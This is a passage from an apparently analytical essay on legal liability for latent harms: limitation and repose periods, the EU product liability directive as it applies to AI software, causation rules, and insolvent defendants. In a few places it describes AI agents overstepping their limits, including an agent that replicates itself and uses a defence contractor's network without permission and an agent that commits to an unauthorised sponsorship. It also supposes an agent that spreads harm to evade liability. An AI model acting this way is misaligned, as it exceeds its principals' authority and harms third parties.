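People living near the plant continued to receive payments after 2017. According to Chemours, DuPont and its successors agreed in 2021 to settle further injury claims for about $83 million. They later paid a verdict of about $40 million in a testicular cancer case, and in 2024 they settled another 74 claims for $58.5 million. These are the later payments most closely connected with the 1984 decision. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, they add only about $5 million to its expected cost, which lowers the break-even probability from 19% to 18%.

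Much larger sums concern other sites and other PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals to which PFOA belongs. In 2021, Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, which now owns the original DuPont company, agreed to share up to $4 billion of costs from conduct before July 2015. By the end of 2025, about $1.3 billion of that was left. By then, New Jersey had secured a settlement worth up to $2 billion, according to CBS News' *Chemours to pay $450 million in first federal settlement over PFAS*, and about 12,200 cases over firefighting foam named DuPont, Chemours or other companies.

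In June 2026, Chemours agreed to penalties and clean-up measures that will cost at least $450 million, in the first federal settlement of its kind with a PFAS manufacturer. The settlement does not resolve DuPont's own liability for past violations (Fortune, 2026). In September, the three companies agreed to pay North Carolina and local bodies $455 million over 15 years. National Law Review's *Tar Heel State Secures $590M from DuPont for PFAS* (2026) also reports a $135 million reserve fund and says a class action covering more than 100,000 residents is still pending.

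The June settlement includes new pollution controls at the West Virginia plant. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450 million* (2026) reports that these controls will cost an estimated $60 million. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, that is about $1.2 million, close to what DuPont would have paid to build the incinerator.

The incinerator would not have prevented most of these liabilities, which come from other plants, other chemicals or firefighting foam. But suppose it could have prevented the whole $4 billion in shared costs, and that the companies paid it all in 2026. At a discount rate of 9.8%, this would add $79 million to the 1984 value of the penalties and lower the break-even probability to 11%. At 5%, it would add $515 million, and even a 3% chance of paying would have justified the incinerator. The later liabilities therefore matter little to a company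 that discounts at 1984 interest rates, but they could change the decision of a company that foresaw them and used a lower rate.

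## Time limits on legal claims

A missed legal deadline can remove a penalty completely, whereas discounting only reduces it. If the victims in the coating example sue one day late, the manufacturer can raise the deadline as a defence and will then normally pay nothing, however good the victims' evidence is.

A statute of limitations gives people a fixed period in which to sue, often two or three years for a personal injury. The period usually starts when the injury happens, which is easy to date for a broken leg but less clear for a latent harm. If the injury is taken to happen when someone breathes in harmful dust, the period ends decades before they feel ill. The discovery rule avoids this by starting the period when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause.

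A statute of repose sets a final deadline counted from the defendant's act or sale, so it can end a claim before the victim has an injury to sue over. Where a state has both a limitation period and a repose period, the victim must meet both deadlines. Courts often pause a limitation period when the defendant has concealed the facts, but they are much less willing to pause a repose period.

Suppose the coating reaches the 1,000 people in year 0, those who fall ill learn the cause in year 20, and they have three years to sue. The penalty then depends on when the three years begin.

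| Rule | Last year to sue | Penalty's value in year 0, no discounting | Penalty's value in year 0, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years from exposure | 3 | $0 | $0 |
| Three years from discovery | 23 | $20 million | $2.97 million |
| Three years from discovery, 10-year repose | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Three years from discovery, 25-year repose | 23 | $20 million | $2.97 million |

With a 10-year repose period, the agent buys the cheaper coating at any discount rate, including zero. A 25-year period restores the penalty, and the agent then buys the safer coating if payment is certain enough. Legislators can offset discounting by raising the fine, and a fine 6.7 times as large offsets 20 years of discounting at 10% a year. Raising the fine has no effect if the claim has expired, because the expected penalty is still zero.

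A deadline also makes small differences in latency matter a great deal. Moving the illnesses from year 24 to year 26 would lower the penalty's present value by 17% at a 10% discount rate, but would eliminate the penalty under a 25-year repose period.

### How toxic injury changed the clock

Tom Urie worked for about 30 years as a fireman on steam locomotives, breathing silica dust from the sand that engines drop on the rails for grip. In 1940, he became too ill to work and learned that he had silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. He sued in 1941 under a federal law that gave railway workers three years to sue. The railroad argued that he must have contracted the disease long before, so he had sued too late. It also argued that each breath of dust was a separate injury, so he could claim only for dust he had breathed in the three years before he sued.

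The US Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). It held that Urie's injury occurred when the accumulated effects of the dust appeared, because Congress could not have meant to punish "blameless ignorance". The Court was interpreting a federal law on railway workers, so its decision did not bind state courts in ordinary injury cases, but many of those courts later adopted a discovery rule too.

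Asbestos made the starting point of the time limit important to far more people. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation since 1936, sued its manufacturers in 1969 after doctors found that his lungs were scarred. He died before the trial. In 1973, a federal appeals court relied on *Urie* to reject the manufacturers' argument that he had sued too late, and upheld the damages award. New York's courts, by contrast, counted from the last exposure, so many claims expired before the people exposed became ill. In 1986, the state's legislature adopted a discovery rule for toxic substances and gave people with expired claims over asbestos and four other substances one year to sue.

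Asbestos can also cause several diseases in the same person, years apart. Henry Wilson was diagnosed with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1973 and with mesothelioma, a cancer, in 1978. If a single three-year time limit had started with the asbestosis diagnosis, his claim for the cancer would have expired two years before doctors found the cancer. In *Wilson v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the cancer claim had a separate time limit.

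While courts were giving victims more time, legislatures were adding final deadlines, known as statutes of repose. Danzon (1984), in *Tort Reform and the Role of Government in Private Insurance Markets*, traces these laws to the mid-1970s, when premiums for medical malpractice and product liability insurance rose by several hundred percent in a single year. After 1975, 38 states shortened their time limits for malpractice claims or capped the discovery period, often with exceptions for children and latent injuries. A survey Danzon cites found 98 statutes in 48 states that could count as statutes of repose for products.

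*CTS v. Waldburger* (2014) showed that a statute of repose can end a claim before the injured people know they have one. CTS, an electronics company, had stored industrial solvents at a plant in North Carolina and sold the site in 1987. Nearby landowners learned in 2009 that their well water contained solvents, and they sued in 2011. North Carolina barred claims brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act, so the landowners' claim had expired in 1997, 12 years before they learned of the contamination.

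The landowners relied on a federal environmental law that imposes a discovery rule on state limitation periods for harm from hazardous substances. The Supreme Court ruled against them, seven to two. The majority concluded that the law did not override repose statutes, because its text refers to statutes of limitations and a report commissioned by Congress had treated repose statutes as a separate problem. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought this reading defeated the purpose of a law meant to help people whose diseases take decades to appear.

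The ruling also affected people who had lived at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina where solvents had contaminated the drinking water from the 1950s to the 1980s. Later in 2014, a federal appeals court held that the state's ten-year period barred their claims against the government. Congress reversed the result with the Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022, which gave anyone who had spent at least 30 days there between August 1953 and the end of 1987 two years to file a claim, despite the state's deadline. The Navy received more than 400,000 claims. In 2023, the government began offering fixed payments of $100,000 to $550,000 for certain diseases to people who preferred not to go to court.

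A law that revives expired claims compensates people, but it can deter only decision-makers who expect it. Few officials in 1953 can have anticipated the law Congress passed 69 years later. If the manufacturer in the coating example had a 10-year repose period and a later law made it pay in year 30, the $20 million would be worth $1.15 million in year 0 at a 10% discount rate. The agent would buy the safer coating only if it put the probability of that law at 87% or higher. Some state courts also hold that their state constitutions forbid reviving expired claims.

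### Why have deadlines at all?

The traditional reason for these limits is that evidence is lost over time. Witnesses die, and companies throw away records that might have cleared them. Danzon acknowledges this but argues instead that long periods of liability are hard to insure.

A court may judge a product 25 years after a company sells it. By then, judges may expect more care and juries may award more money. If everyone could foresee these changes, today's customers would pay higher prices to cover standards that a later generation will set. If the company does not set money aside for future claims, it cannot easily raise its prices later to cover them, because new competitors without old liabilities would undercut it. The cost then falls on its owners or, if it goes bankrupt, on the victims.

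Insurance is expensive because nobody can foresee changes in the law. An insurer can usually spread risk by covering many companies, since their accidents are mostly independent. But a court ruling that makes claims easier to win affects all of an insurer's policyholders at once. Danzon notes that in the extreme case, covering a thousand companies is no safer than covering one. She calculates that an insurer wanting at most a 1% chance of collecting too little might have to charge about three times its expected claims, plus overheads, though she does not suggest that insurers charged that much. She argues that some of the premium would pay for legal uncertainty and would give the company little guidance on how much care to take.

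Danzon therefore favours short repose periods, and even shorter ones where the law changes quickly. Victims who fall ill later would rely on their own insurance or on public disability benefits. She accepts that a repose period would have to last at least 20 years to cover cancer, but thinks the cost of the added uncertainty would probably exceed the benefit.

Listokin (2002), in *Efficient Time Bars?*, defends time limits on criminal prosecution because offenders tend to discount the future more than society does. Punishing them long after the crime therefore deters very little and can still cost a great deal. His simulations suggest that some American limitation periods are close to the best length, though he thinks this is probably luck.

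To test the argument on the coating, suppose that the $20 million of harm is spread evenly over years 16 to 35, at $1 million a year, and that the manufacturer pays for each year's harm in that year. A 25-year deadline removes half of the payments. At a 10% discount rate, however, it removes only 28% of their present value, because the later payments are already discounted more. At 3%, it removes 43%. Listokin's reasoning therefore works best for decision-makers who discount the future heavily. It also depends on punishment being costly to society, as prison is. Damages mostly move money from the defendant to the victim, so the main cost to society is the lawsuit.

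Long-latency disease is the main difficulty for both arguments. A ten-year limit counted from first exposure would have barred claims by more than 99% of the Korean mesothelioma patients that Huh and colleagues studied. If a ten-year limit had applied separately to each year's emissions, claims over DuPont's 1984 emissions would have expired in 1994, nine years before serious press coverage of PFOA began.

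Danzon's alternative would cover some of the victims' losses, but it would not deter the manufacturer. The manufacturer's agent would save $1 million on the coating, while other people's insurers and the taxpayer would pay for $20 million of expected harm. Her argument is strongest when nobody could have foreseen the injury, because a penalty for an unforeseeable harm cannot change the decision. It is much weaker when the decision-maker has data on the risk, as the agent does.

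Uncertainty about future law also has a narrower remedy. For diseases caused by work, Danzon suggests limiting benefits to the level that applied at the time of exposure, plus the return that money set aside then would have earned. Applying the same limit to product claims would protect companies and insurers from later increases in awards without letting the whole claim expire.

### The European Union's 25-year rule

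The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps a ten-year deadline for most claims over defective products but gives people with latent injuries more time to claim. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable to individuals, who must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Products now explicitly include software, and *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) lists AI systems, operating systems and apps among the software covered. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

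Claimants face two time limits:

- **Limitation period.** They have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company they could hold liable. The clock does not start until all three conditions hold.
- **Expiry period.** This is the EU's name for a repose period. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market or into service, or 25 years after if the latency of a personal injury prevented the victim from suing within ten.

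If the manufacturer sells the coated goods in the EU in year 0, people who fall ill in year 20 have three years to sue, until year 23. Someone who falls ill in year 24 has only one year, because the expiry period ends in year 25.

The longer period does not cover damage to property or data, however slowly it appears. It also seems not to cover a hidden defect that injures someone suddenly. Suppose an attacker uses a backdoor in a water company's control software 12 years after its release and poisons customers, who fall ill the same day. Because their injuries were not latent, the ten-year period would already have ended their claims under the directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) supports this reading, describing the extension as one for injuries whose symptoms, according to medical evidence, are slow to emerge.

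Psychological harm can qualify if it is medically recognised. Depression that emerges 15 years after a child used a companion chatbot might fall within the 25 years. An adult's difficulty in making friends probably would not qualify, unless it amounted to a recognised illness.

Even 25 years is short for mesothelioma. If latencies follow a bell curve with the Korean average and spread, roughly three patients in four fall ill more than 25 years after first exposure. The proportion who miss the deadline would be higher, because the EU's time limit runs from when the product goes on the market and many people first encounter it later. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The coating manufacturer could not use this defence, because its agent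 had the data.

A victim who is too late under the directive may still have a claim under national negligence law, which has its own deadlines. But a member state generally cannot lengthen the directive's time limits.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", excluded that day, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no extension for latent injury. If a toxic toy went on sale on 8 December 2026, claims under EU product law would expire in December 2036, but if it went on sale a day later, a child with a latent injury could sue until December 2051.

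National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and most were behind schedule. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, 12 other states as having draft laws, seven as having taken first steps and five as having made no known progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed Lithuania as unfinished in early November, but Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's number and the date parliament adopted it. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline.

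A directive generally does not bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, so victims in a state that is late in adopting it may have to use the old rules for a time. The delay may do little harm to people with latent injuries. The ten-year period for the first products under the new rules ends in December 2036, and a state can add the longer period before then if its law also covers products sold since 9 December 2026.

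Great Britain, which is outside the EU, still has a ten-year limit. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes a 25-year limit for latent harm in its consultation *Product liability*. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make final recommendations late that year.

### Software that keeps changing

Unlike a tin of paint, which goes on the market once, an AI service may change every week, and it is unclear how often the time limit on claims should restart. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) confirms that the EU rules cover software supplied as an online service, so the question will affect many AI agents.

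Under the European Union's directive, the expiry period restarts when a product returns to the market or to service after a "substantial modification". If product safety rules set a threshold for what is substantial, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A routine security fix would not restart the period. Retraining an agent that buys office supplies to choose industrial chemicals probably would, unless the developer had foreseen that use from the start.

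Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, suggests that a later "substantial modification or update" could bring an older product under the new rules. That is broader than the directive's wording, under which an ordinary update does not bring the product as a whole under those rules.

A series of small updates is harder to classify. After ten years of monthly changes, a service may have little in common with the version first released, even if no single update was substantial. The definition refers to the product's *original* performance, so victims could argue that the changes should be added together. A developer could reply that it assessed each update separately and that none increased the risk.

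It is also unclear whether an update starts a new time limit. Suppose a company releases an AI health adviser in January 2027, and a minor update in 2036 introduces a dosing error that causes a patient immediate injury in 2038. If the time limit runs only from 2027, the claim expires a year before the injury. If the update counts as a separate product, the patient has until 2046. Michot and Kristensen include updates in the definition of software, which might suggest the second reading. APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, has raised the same question about British law. The Law Commission proposes to restart the time limit after a substantial modification by a producer, which would not settle the question for minor updates.

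Under the directive, software remains within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release. But the expiry period starts when the product goes on the market, even if the developer still controls it. A developer could therefore be responsible for keeping an old service safe after most claims about it have expired.

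The 25-year period for claims can start before the harmful decision. Suppose the purchasing agent had been on the EU market for six years when it chose the coating, and had never been substantially modified. If a court found the agent defective, the period for claims against its developer would end in year 19, one year before the first illness. Claims against the manufacturer of the coated goods would run until year 25, because those goods went on the market in year 0.

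If a substantial modification did restart the time limit for claims against the developer, it might not help people harmed by an earlier version. The natural reading is that the new start date applies only to damage caused by the modified product. Someone who followed bad advice from the health adviser in 2028 and developed kidney disease 25 years later would be too late to claim if the limit ran from 2027. A limit running from a major redesign in 2034 would leave them enough time, but on this reading it would not cover advice given before the redesign. A patient who used the service both before and after the redesign would then have to show which version gave the advice that caused the disease.

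## Proving the cause of a harm years later

A victim who sues in time still has to prove who caused the harm, and this gets harder every year as records and witnesses disappear. The victim may also smoke, change jobs or move to a more polluted city in the meantime, which adds other possible causes. The disease itself seldom shows who was responsible. Lung cancer can come from asbestos, tobacco or something else, and even a mesothelioma, which almost certainly came from asbestos, does not show whose asbestos it was.

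### The more-likely-than-not standard

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the harm. If the probability is above 50%, the court treats the cause as proved and awards full damages; otherwise it awards nothing.

For a disease with several possible causes, the best evidence is often epidemiology, which compares illness in groups of people with and without an exposure. Dividing the exposed group's risk by the other group's gives the relative risk, *RR*. If the exposure simply adds cases to those that would have occurred anyway, the chance that it caused a particular exposed person's illness is

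(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

When an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, the probability that it caused a given case is 50%, so a claimant who relies on statistics alone needs a relative risk above 2. Schachtman Law, a blog on scientific evidence, quotes this threshold from a 1994 manual for American federal judges and notes that later editions treated it with more nuance. Lord Phillips, a judge in the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), accepted the logic but called a figure just over 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding about one person. Such a figure only narrowly exceeds the threshold, and the underlying studies may be unreliable.

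Suppose the illness in the coating example also has natural causes, which give everyone a 4% chance of getting it in year 20. The coating raises that chance to 6%. About 60 of the 1,000 people fall ill, 20 of them because of the coating, and nobody can tell which 20. The chance that the coating caused any one person's illness is one in three, so all 60 lose in court. The manufacturer pays nothing for $20 million of harm, and an agent that knows the background rate buys the cheaper coating. Better research would not help the victims, since a perfect study would only confirm that the relative risk is 1.5.

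If the background risk is already above 50%, no exposure can double it. In the 1970s, the British judge Lord Salmon imagined an employer whose failure to provide showers raised its workers' risk of a skin disease from 52% to 90%. The employer would escape liability, although 38 of every 90 sick workers would have stayed healthy with showers. Lord Salmon thought this result made no sense. Lord Phillips replied that the standard was inherently capable of producing capricious results.

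### DES and market shares

Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years later. Judith Sindell, who had a malignant tumour removed, blamed the drug but could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whichever brand was in stock.

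California already had a rule for victims who cannot tell which of two wrongdoers hurt them. When two hunters negligently fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye, the state's highest court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. But Sindell's appeal involved only five companies, and quite possibly none of them had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California therefore devised a new rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), by four votes to three. If a victim sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a part of the award equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

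Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the victim's injury. That is true of each case alone, but a company deciding whether to sell a drug cares about its total liability. If 1,000 daughters sue, a company with a fifth of the market pays a fifth of each award. Its total is about what it would pay to compensate in full the 200 daughters its own pills harmed, which is the amount that would give it the right incentive.

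The majority did not say how large a share had to be to count as substantial. In *Murphy v. Squibb* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that 10% of national sales was not enough, so a victim who can find only one small seller still gets nothing.

### Asbestos and several employers

British courts faced a similar problem in *Fairchild* (2002), which concerned workers who developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos dust at several jobs. Each employer had broken its duty to protect them. A single fibre might have started the tumour, or fibres from several jobs together, and doctors could not tell which. The lower court rejected every claim, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this and held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

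The next dispute was over how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), a majority of the House of Lords held that an employer had to pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Because mesothelioma takes decades to appear, many of the other employers no longer existed, and victims would have lost those employers' shares. Within months, Parliament passed section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which makes each responsible employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma but lets it claim contributions from the others. Section 3 applies to no other disease. When the Court of Appeal extended *Fairchild* to lung cancer caused by asbestos, each defendant still owed only its own portion, according to At Work Partnership, a British publisher on workplace health.

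The damages in Enid Costello's case depended heavily on which rule the court applied. She worked at a factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The trial judge found that asbestos at the factory had raised her risk from 24 cases per million to 28.39, an 18% increase, which puts the chance that it caused her illness at about 15%. He dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. Under *Barker*, the company would have owed about 15% of the damages. The UK Supreme Court held that *Fairchild* applied even though the only other source was asbestos in the general air, so the company had to pay full damages under the 2006 Act.

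Lord Phillips also asked, about *Barker*, why judges who can measure each employer's share of the risk should not check whether any one share exceeds half. But under that test, three employers with equal shares would each pay nothing, and each could have foreseen this when deciding how much to spend on controlling dust.

### Thresholds and proportional liability

Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, analysed how these rules affect the decision to take care. He argued that the threshold distorts incentives when a company's probability of causation falls systematically on one side of it. A company pays too little if it is always below the threshold and too much if it is always above. Under proportional liability, each victim receives their loss multiplied by the probability that the company caused it, so the company's total bill matches the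 harm it does.

The coating causes $20 million of expected harm in every row of the table below. Only the background risk of the same illness differs between rows, and the figures are not discounted.

| Background risk | People who fall ill | Chance that the coating caused a given case | Bill under the threshold | Bill under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% | $20 million | $20 million |
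| 1% | 30 | 67% | $30 million | $20 million |
| 2% | 40 | 50% | $0 | $20 million |
| 4% | 60 | 33% | $0 | $20 million |

At least under negligence, setting liability too high is less of a problem than setting it too low. A manufacturer that buys the safer coating isn't negligent and owes nothing, so the extra $10 million in the second row gives it no reason to do more than the law requires. But under strict liability, it might spend up to $30 million to prevent $20 million of harm.

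The threshold works about as well as proportional liability when a company's cases fall on both sides of it. If 50 sick people each have a 70% chance of being the company's victims and another 50 have a 30% chance, the company probably harmed 50 of them, and it pays for 50. But a decision-maker with good data could arrange its cases so that they all fall below the threshold. If a coating gives 1,000 people an extra 2% risk on top of a background risk of 1.5%, the company owes $35 million, but it would owe nothing if it spread the same harm over 2,000 people at an extra 1% each. A human manager is unlikely to work this out, but an agent told to minimise legal costs might.

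The best argument for the threshold is that it produces smaller errors in individual cases. When the chance of causation is one in three and the loss is $1 million, awarding nothing is wrong by $1 million a third of the time, an average error of $333,000. Awarding $333,000 to everyone is wrong every time, by $444,000 on average. Proportional liability also leads to more lawsuits, each worth less. These drawbacks are serious for a court that wants to do justice between two people, but they matter less if the aim is to influence a choice that affects a thousand people at once.

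### Finding the agent

When an AI agent buys a coating that later makes people ill, a victim may also have to prove the agent's role in the harm. Health data may show that the coating caused the illness without showing why the agent bought it or which company's software was at fault. A claim against the manufacturer of the coated goods often doesn't require that evidence, because the goods show which coating was used. But a victim who alleges negligence has to show what information the agent had about the risk, and a victim who sues the agent's developer has to show that the agent was defective.

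Arbel and colleagues describe how hard it could be to prove the cause of a harm after only three months. In their fictional example, an assistant asked to speed up a home internet connection creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Together, the agents end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company will claim the agent that approved the connection.

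Long supply chains also make the cause harder to prove. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which one company provides the model, another builds the agent and a third may run the platform where it works with other agents. After twenty years, the model will probably have been out of service for most of that time. Gabison and Xian note that these systems can behave differently when given the same prompt twice, so even a preserved copy might not repeat the original choice. Investigators could run the copy a thousand times and count how often it picks the cheaper coating, but only if they also had the original instructions and data.

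Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the log of an agent's interactions as the main evidence of what caused a harm. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to arrange meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log could show the step at which the agent went from seeking meetings, which the man had authorised, to spending money, which he had not. Yao also cites a California law, AB 316, that stops developers and users from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The victim must still identify whose system caused the harm.

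### How long the records last

Article 19 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

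Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into products such as machinery and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the amendment also clarifies a grace period for older systems.

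A purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so its provider might have no duty under these articles. If it were high-risk, the provider could still delete the log of the coating decision more than 19 years before the first illness. The provider could discard the technical documentation in year 10, or in year 4 if the agent had already been on the market for six years when it chose the coating. That documentation describes how the system works in general, so it would not explain this purchase. The EU's product liability directive allows claims for latent injury for up to 25 years, so the right to sue can outlast the records by decades.

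The directive helps people who cannot prove their case. A court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has, so a company cannot be required to produce logs it has lawfully deleted.

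### Which answers work for AI agents

Market-share liability needs interchangeable products and known sellers. DES pills were chemically identical, and courts could at least estimate how many each company had sold. Two AI agents built on the same model, however, can act very differently if their instructions and tools differ. The rule might work if many companies sold agents built on the same flawed model. But when anyone can download a model and run it privately, nobody knows the market shares.

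The *Fairchild* rule seems to fit some chains of agents. Suppose coding agents from three companies each leave a similar weakness in a water company's software, and an attacker gets in through one of them. Each of the three companies has increased the same risk. But Lord Rodger, one of the judges in *Fairchild*, described the rule as one for claimants who have proved all they possibly can, when the state of science leaves the cause uncertain. A court might not extend it to a case in which somebody deleted a log that would have shown which weakness the attacker used.

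Proportional liability is easier to transfer because it requires only a probability of causation. The probability that the coating caused the harm comes from health data, but the probability that the agent influenced the decision would have to come from logs or from tests on a preserved model.

Agent identifiers, which would tie each agent's actions to a person or company, could cheaply solve part of the problem. An identifier on a purchase order would show whom to sue, if somebody kept the register of identifiers for decades. Unlike identifiers, logs would show what information the agent had, but they may contain private messages, medical details and trade secrets, and keeping them for 20 years prolongs the risk of theft. Data protection law also generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

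Storage seems a smaller obstacle. If an agent produces 2.5 gigabytes of text logs a year and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a full 20-year archive costs $12 a year. A company running a million such agents would pay $12 million a year. Keeping full logs only for decisions that could cause latent harm, such as the choice of a chemical, would reduce both the cost and the intrusion. Companies may still prefer to delete these logs, much as DuPont's executives preferred to put off a health study until somebody sued. A rule presuming that missing logs would have counted against the company would give companies a reason to keep them.

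If the victims of the coating have a 50% chance of proving their case, the penalty's value in year 0, at a 10% discount rate, falls from $2.97 million to $1.49 million. That is still more than the $1 million saving, so the agent buys the safer coating. If lost records cut the chance to 30%, the value falls to $0.89 million and the agent buys the cheaper one. When the chance of proof shrinks by the same fraction each year, reaching 50% after 20 years, the effect is the same as raising the discount rate from 10% to about 13.9%. These figures hold only if the manufacturer still exists in year 20 and can pay.

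## Defendants that are gone or insolvent when harm appears

A court award is worth only as much as the defendant can pay. If the manufacturer in the coating example owes $20 million in year 20 but has only $5 million left, its victims get at most $5 million. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets are gone or too small to cover the award.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to the decision to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything. If *A* stands for the actor's assets and *S* for the award, the penalty that counts is the smaller of the two:

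effective penalty = min(*S*, *A*)

Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

For a latent harm, a defendant can lose only the assets it will have when the claims arrive. At a 10% discount rate, a manufacturer that expects to have less than $6.7 million in year 20 has too little at stake to be deterred, so its agent buys the cheaper coating even if payment is otherwise certain. If the victims have only a 50% chance of proving their case, that threshold doubles to about $13.5 million.

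Poor defendants also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is why Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, later studied laws that require people to have either a minimum level of assets or liability insurance.

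### Missing defendants and poor defendants

A victim may also go unpaid because nobody can find the defendant or prove the case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that this can have quite different effects from insolvency, though economists long treated the two as the same problem. A defendant who may escape altogether pays, on average, a fixed proportion of the harm, while an insolvent one pays in full up to the value of its assets.

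Suppose two manufacturers would each cause $20 million of harm. One is rich but has a 25% chance of being held liable. The other is certain to be held liable but will have $5 million when the claims arrive, whatever it spends today. Ignoring discounting, each expects to pay $5 million. Each can buy a $2 million sealant that would halve the number of victims. The rich manufacturer's expected payment would fall to $2.5 million, so the sealant is worth buying. The poor one would still owe $10 million and lose all of its $5 million, so the sealant would not reduce its payment.

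Raising the award to $80 million would bring the rich manufacturer's expected payment back to $20 million but leave the poor one's at $5 million.

The two problems have the same effect in the simplest case, where precautions change only the chance of a single accident of fixed size. Latent harms to large groups rarely fit that case, because when 1,000 people breathe in something toxic, some will almost certainly fall ill, and precautions mainly change how many. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's model of precautions that reduce the size of the harm, a firm takes either proper care or none, depending on its assets.

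Shavell expected insolvency to weaken deterrence less under negligence than under strict liability, because a negligence rule holds a firm that takes reasonable care liable for nothing. Suppose a firm has $11 million at stake, and $1 million of precautions, paid from other funds, would cut the chance of a $20 million accident from 10% to 2%. Under strict liability, carelessness costs the firm an expected $1.1 million, while care costs $1 million plus $220,000 in remaining expected liability, so the firm is careless. Under negligence, care costs only the $1 million, so the firm takes care.

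Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that this advantage can vanish if a negligent firm escapes liability for accidents that would have happened anyway. The firm in this example would then pay for only eight of every ten accidents. Its expected bill for carelessness would drop to $880,000, so it would choose to be careless again.

Some economists have argued that a poor firm may instead take too much care. If the firm has a 40% chance of an accident that bankrupts it, a dollar spent on safety costs its owners only 60 cents on average, because they would have lost that dollar anyway 40% of the time. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon reply in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997) that sensible owners would take the dollar out of the firm as a dividend. This reply seems especially strong for latent harms, because owners have decades to take the money out.

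### Surviving until the harm appears

A company with ample assets today may not exist in 20 years. If it has the same chance *h* of disappearing each year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the expected penalty falls to that fraction of what it would otherwise be.

The coating penalty was worth $1.49 million in year 0, given a 10% discount rate and a 50% chance of proof. If the manufacturer also has a 3% chance of disappearing each year, it has a 54% chance of surviving to year 20, which reduces that value to about $0.81 million. This is less than the $1 million saving, so the agent now buys the cheaper coating.

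| Yearly chance of disappearing | Chance of surviving 20 years | Chance of surviving 34 years | Penalty's value in year 0, payment in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | $1.49 million |
| 1% | 82% | 71% | $1.22 million |
| 3% | 54% | 36% | $0.81 million |
| 5% | 36% | 17% | $0.53 million |
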